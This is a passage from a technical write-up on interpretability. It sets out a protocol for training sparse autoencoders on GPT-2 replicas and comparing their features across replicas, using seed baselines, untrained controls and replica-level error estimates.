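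Matching can also be a first step towards comparing whole dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Michael Lan and colleagues paired features from different language models by the correlation of their activations. They then tested whether features close together in one model had partners close together in the other, and found significant similarity. Like CKA, the method compares relations inside each model. But it covers only features that have a partner, and two models can share an overall arrangement even if many individual features differ. For GPT-2 replicas, a high score would need to be compared with the score for two SAEs on one replica, the same baseline used for match rates.

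### A protocol for SAEs on replicas

1. **Mask the first position.** Leave whatever token is there, including an added end-of-text token, out of the SAE's training data, the explained variance and the matching. Keep it in the model's input, because removing it would turn the next token into the new first position.
2. **Fix the scale on ordinary tokens.** For each replica and layer, subtract the mean activation and divide by the root-mean-square norm, computing both without the first position. Use the same two values in training and evaluation. In the example with spikes of 3,000 and 1,000, ordinary tokens then have the same average size in both replicas.
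3. **Match the sparsity.** Use the same k, or adjust λ for each replica until the average number of active features per ordinary token is equal. Keep the dictionary size, training text, context length and number of training tokens the same. ReLU SAEs give a more stable baseline and TopK SAEs a better reconstruction, so the choice depends on whether the aim is to compare features or to explain as much as possible.
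4. **Train at least three SAE seeds per replica.** *PhysSAE* (2026) did this for networks that solve physics equations, training three SAEs for each separately trained network. Use the same texts in the same order for all of them, so that the SAE seed changes only the initial weights.
5. **Match every pair of SAEs by activations.** Five replicas with three SAEs each give 15 pairs within a replica and 90 between replicas. Record the number of live features and each feature's energy as well, so that rare features do not dominate the result unnoticed.
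6. **Include an untrained control.** Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, although automatic tests of interpretability still gave many of them high scores. Stanford's checkpoints from step 10 could serve the same purpose for each replica.

The results should include the match rates both for SAEs trained on the same replica and for SAEs trained on different replicas. For example, if SAEs on the same replica share 60% of their features and SAEs on different replicas share 45%, the evidence that the replicas differ is the gap of 15 percentage points. The 55% of features with no match across replicas can't all be counted as specific to one replica, because 40% have no match even when the replica is the same.

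The uncertainty also has two parts, one from the choice of evaluation text and one from variation between training runs. The 90 pairs between replicas come from only five training runs, so an error estimate should resample whole replicas, not individual pairs. Adding evaluation text does not reduce the variation between runs. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared seed agreement on two topics in their smallest model, the confidence interval that reflected variation between five SAE seeds was almost three times as wide as the one that reflected only the choice of documents. Replicas also differ in the model's own seed, which adds further variation.
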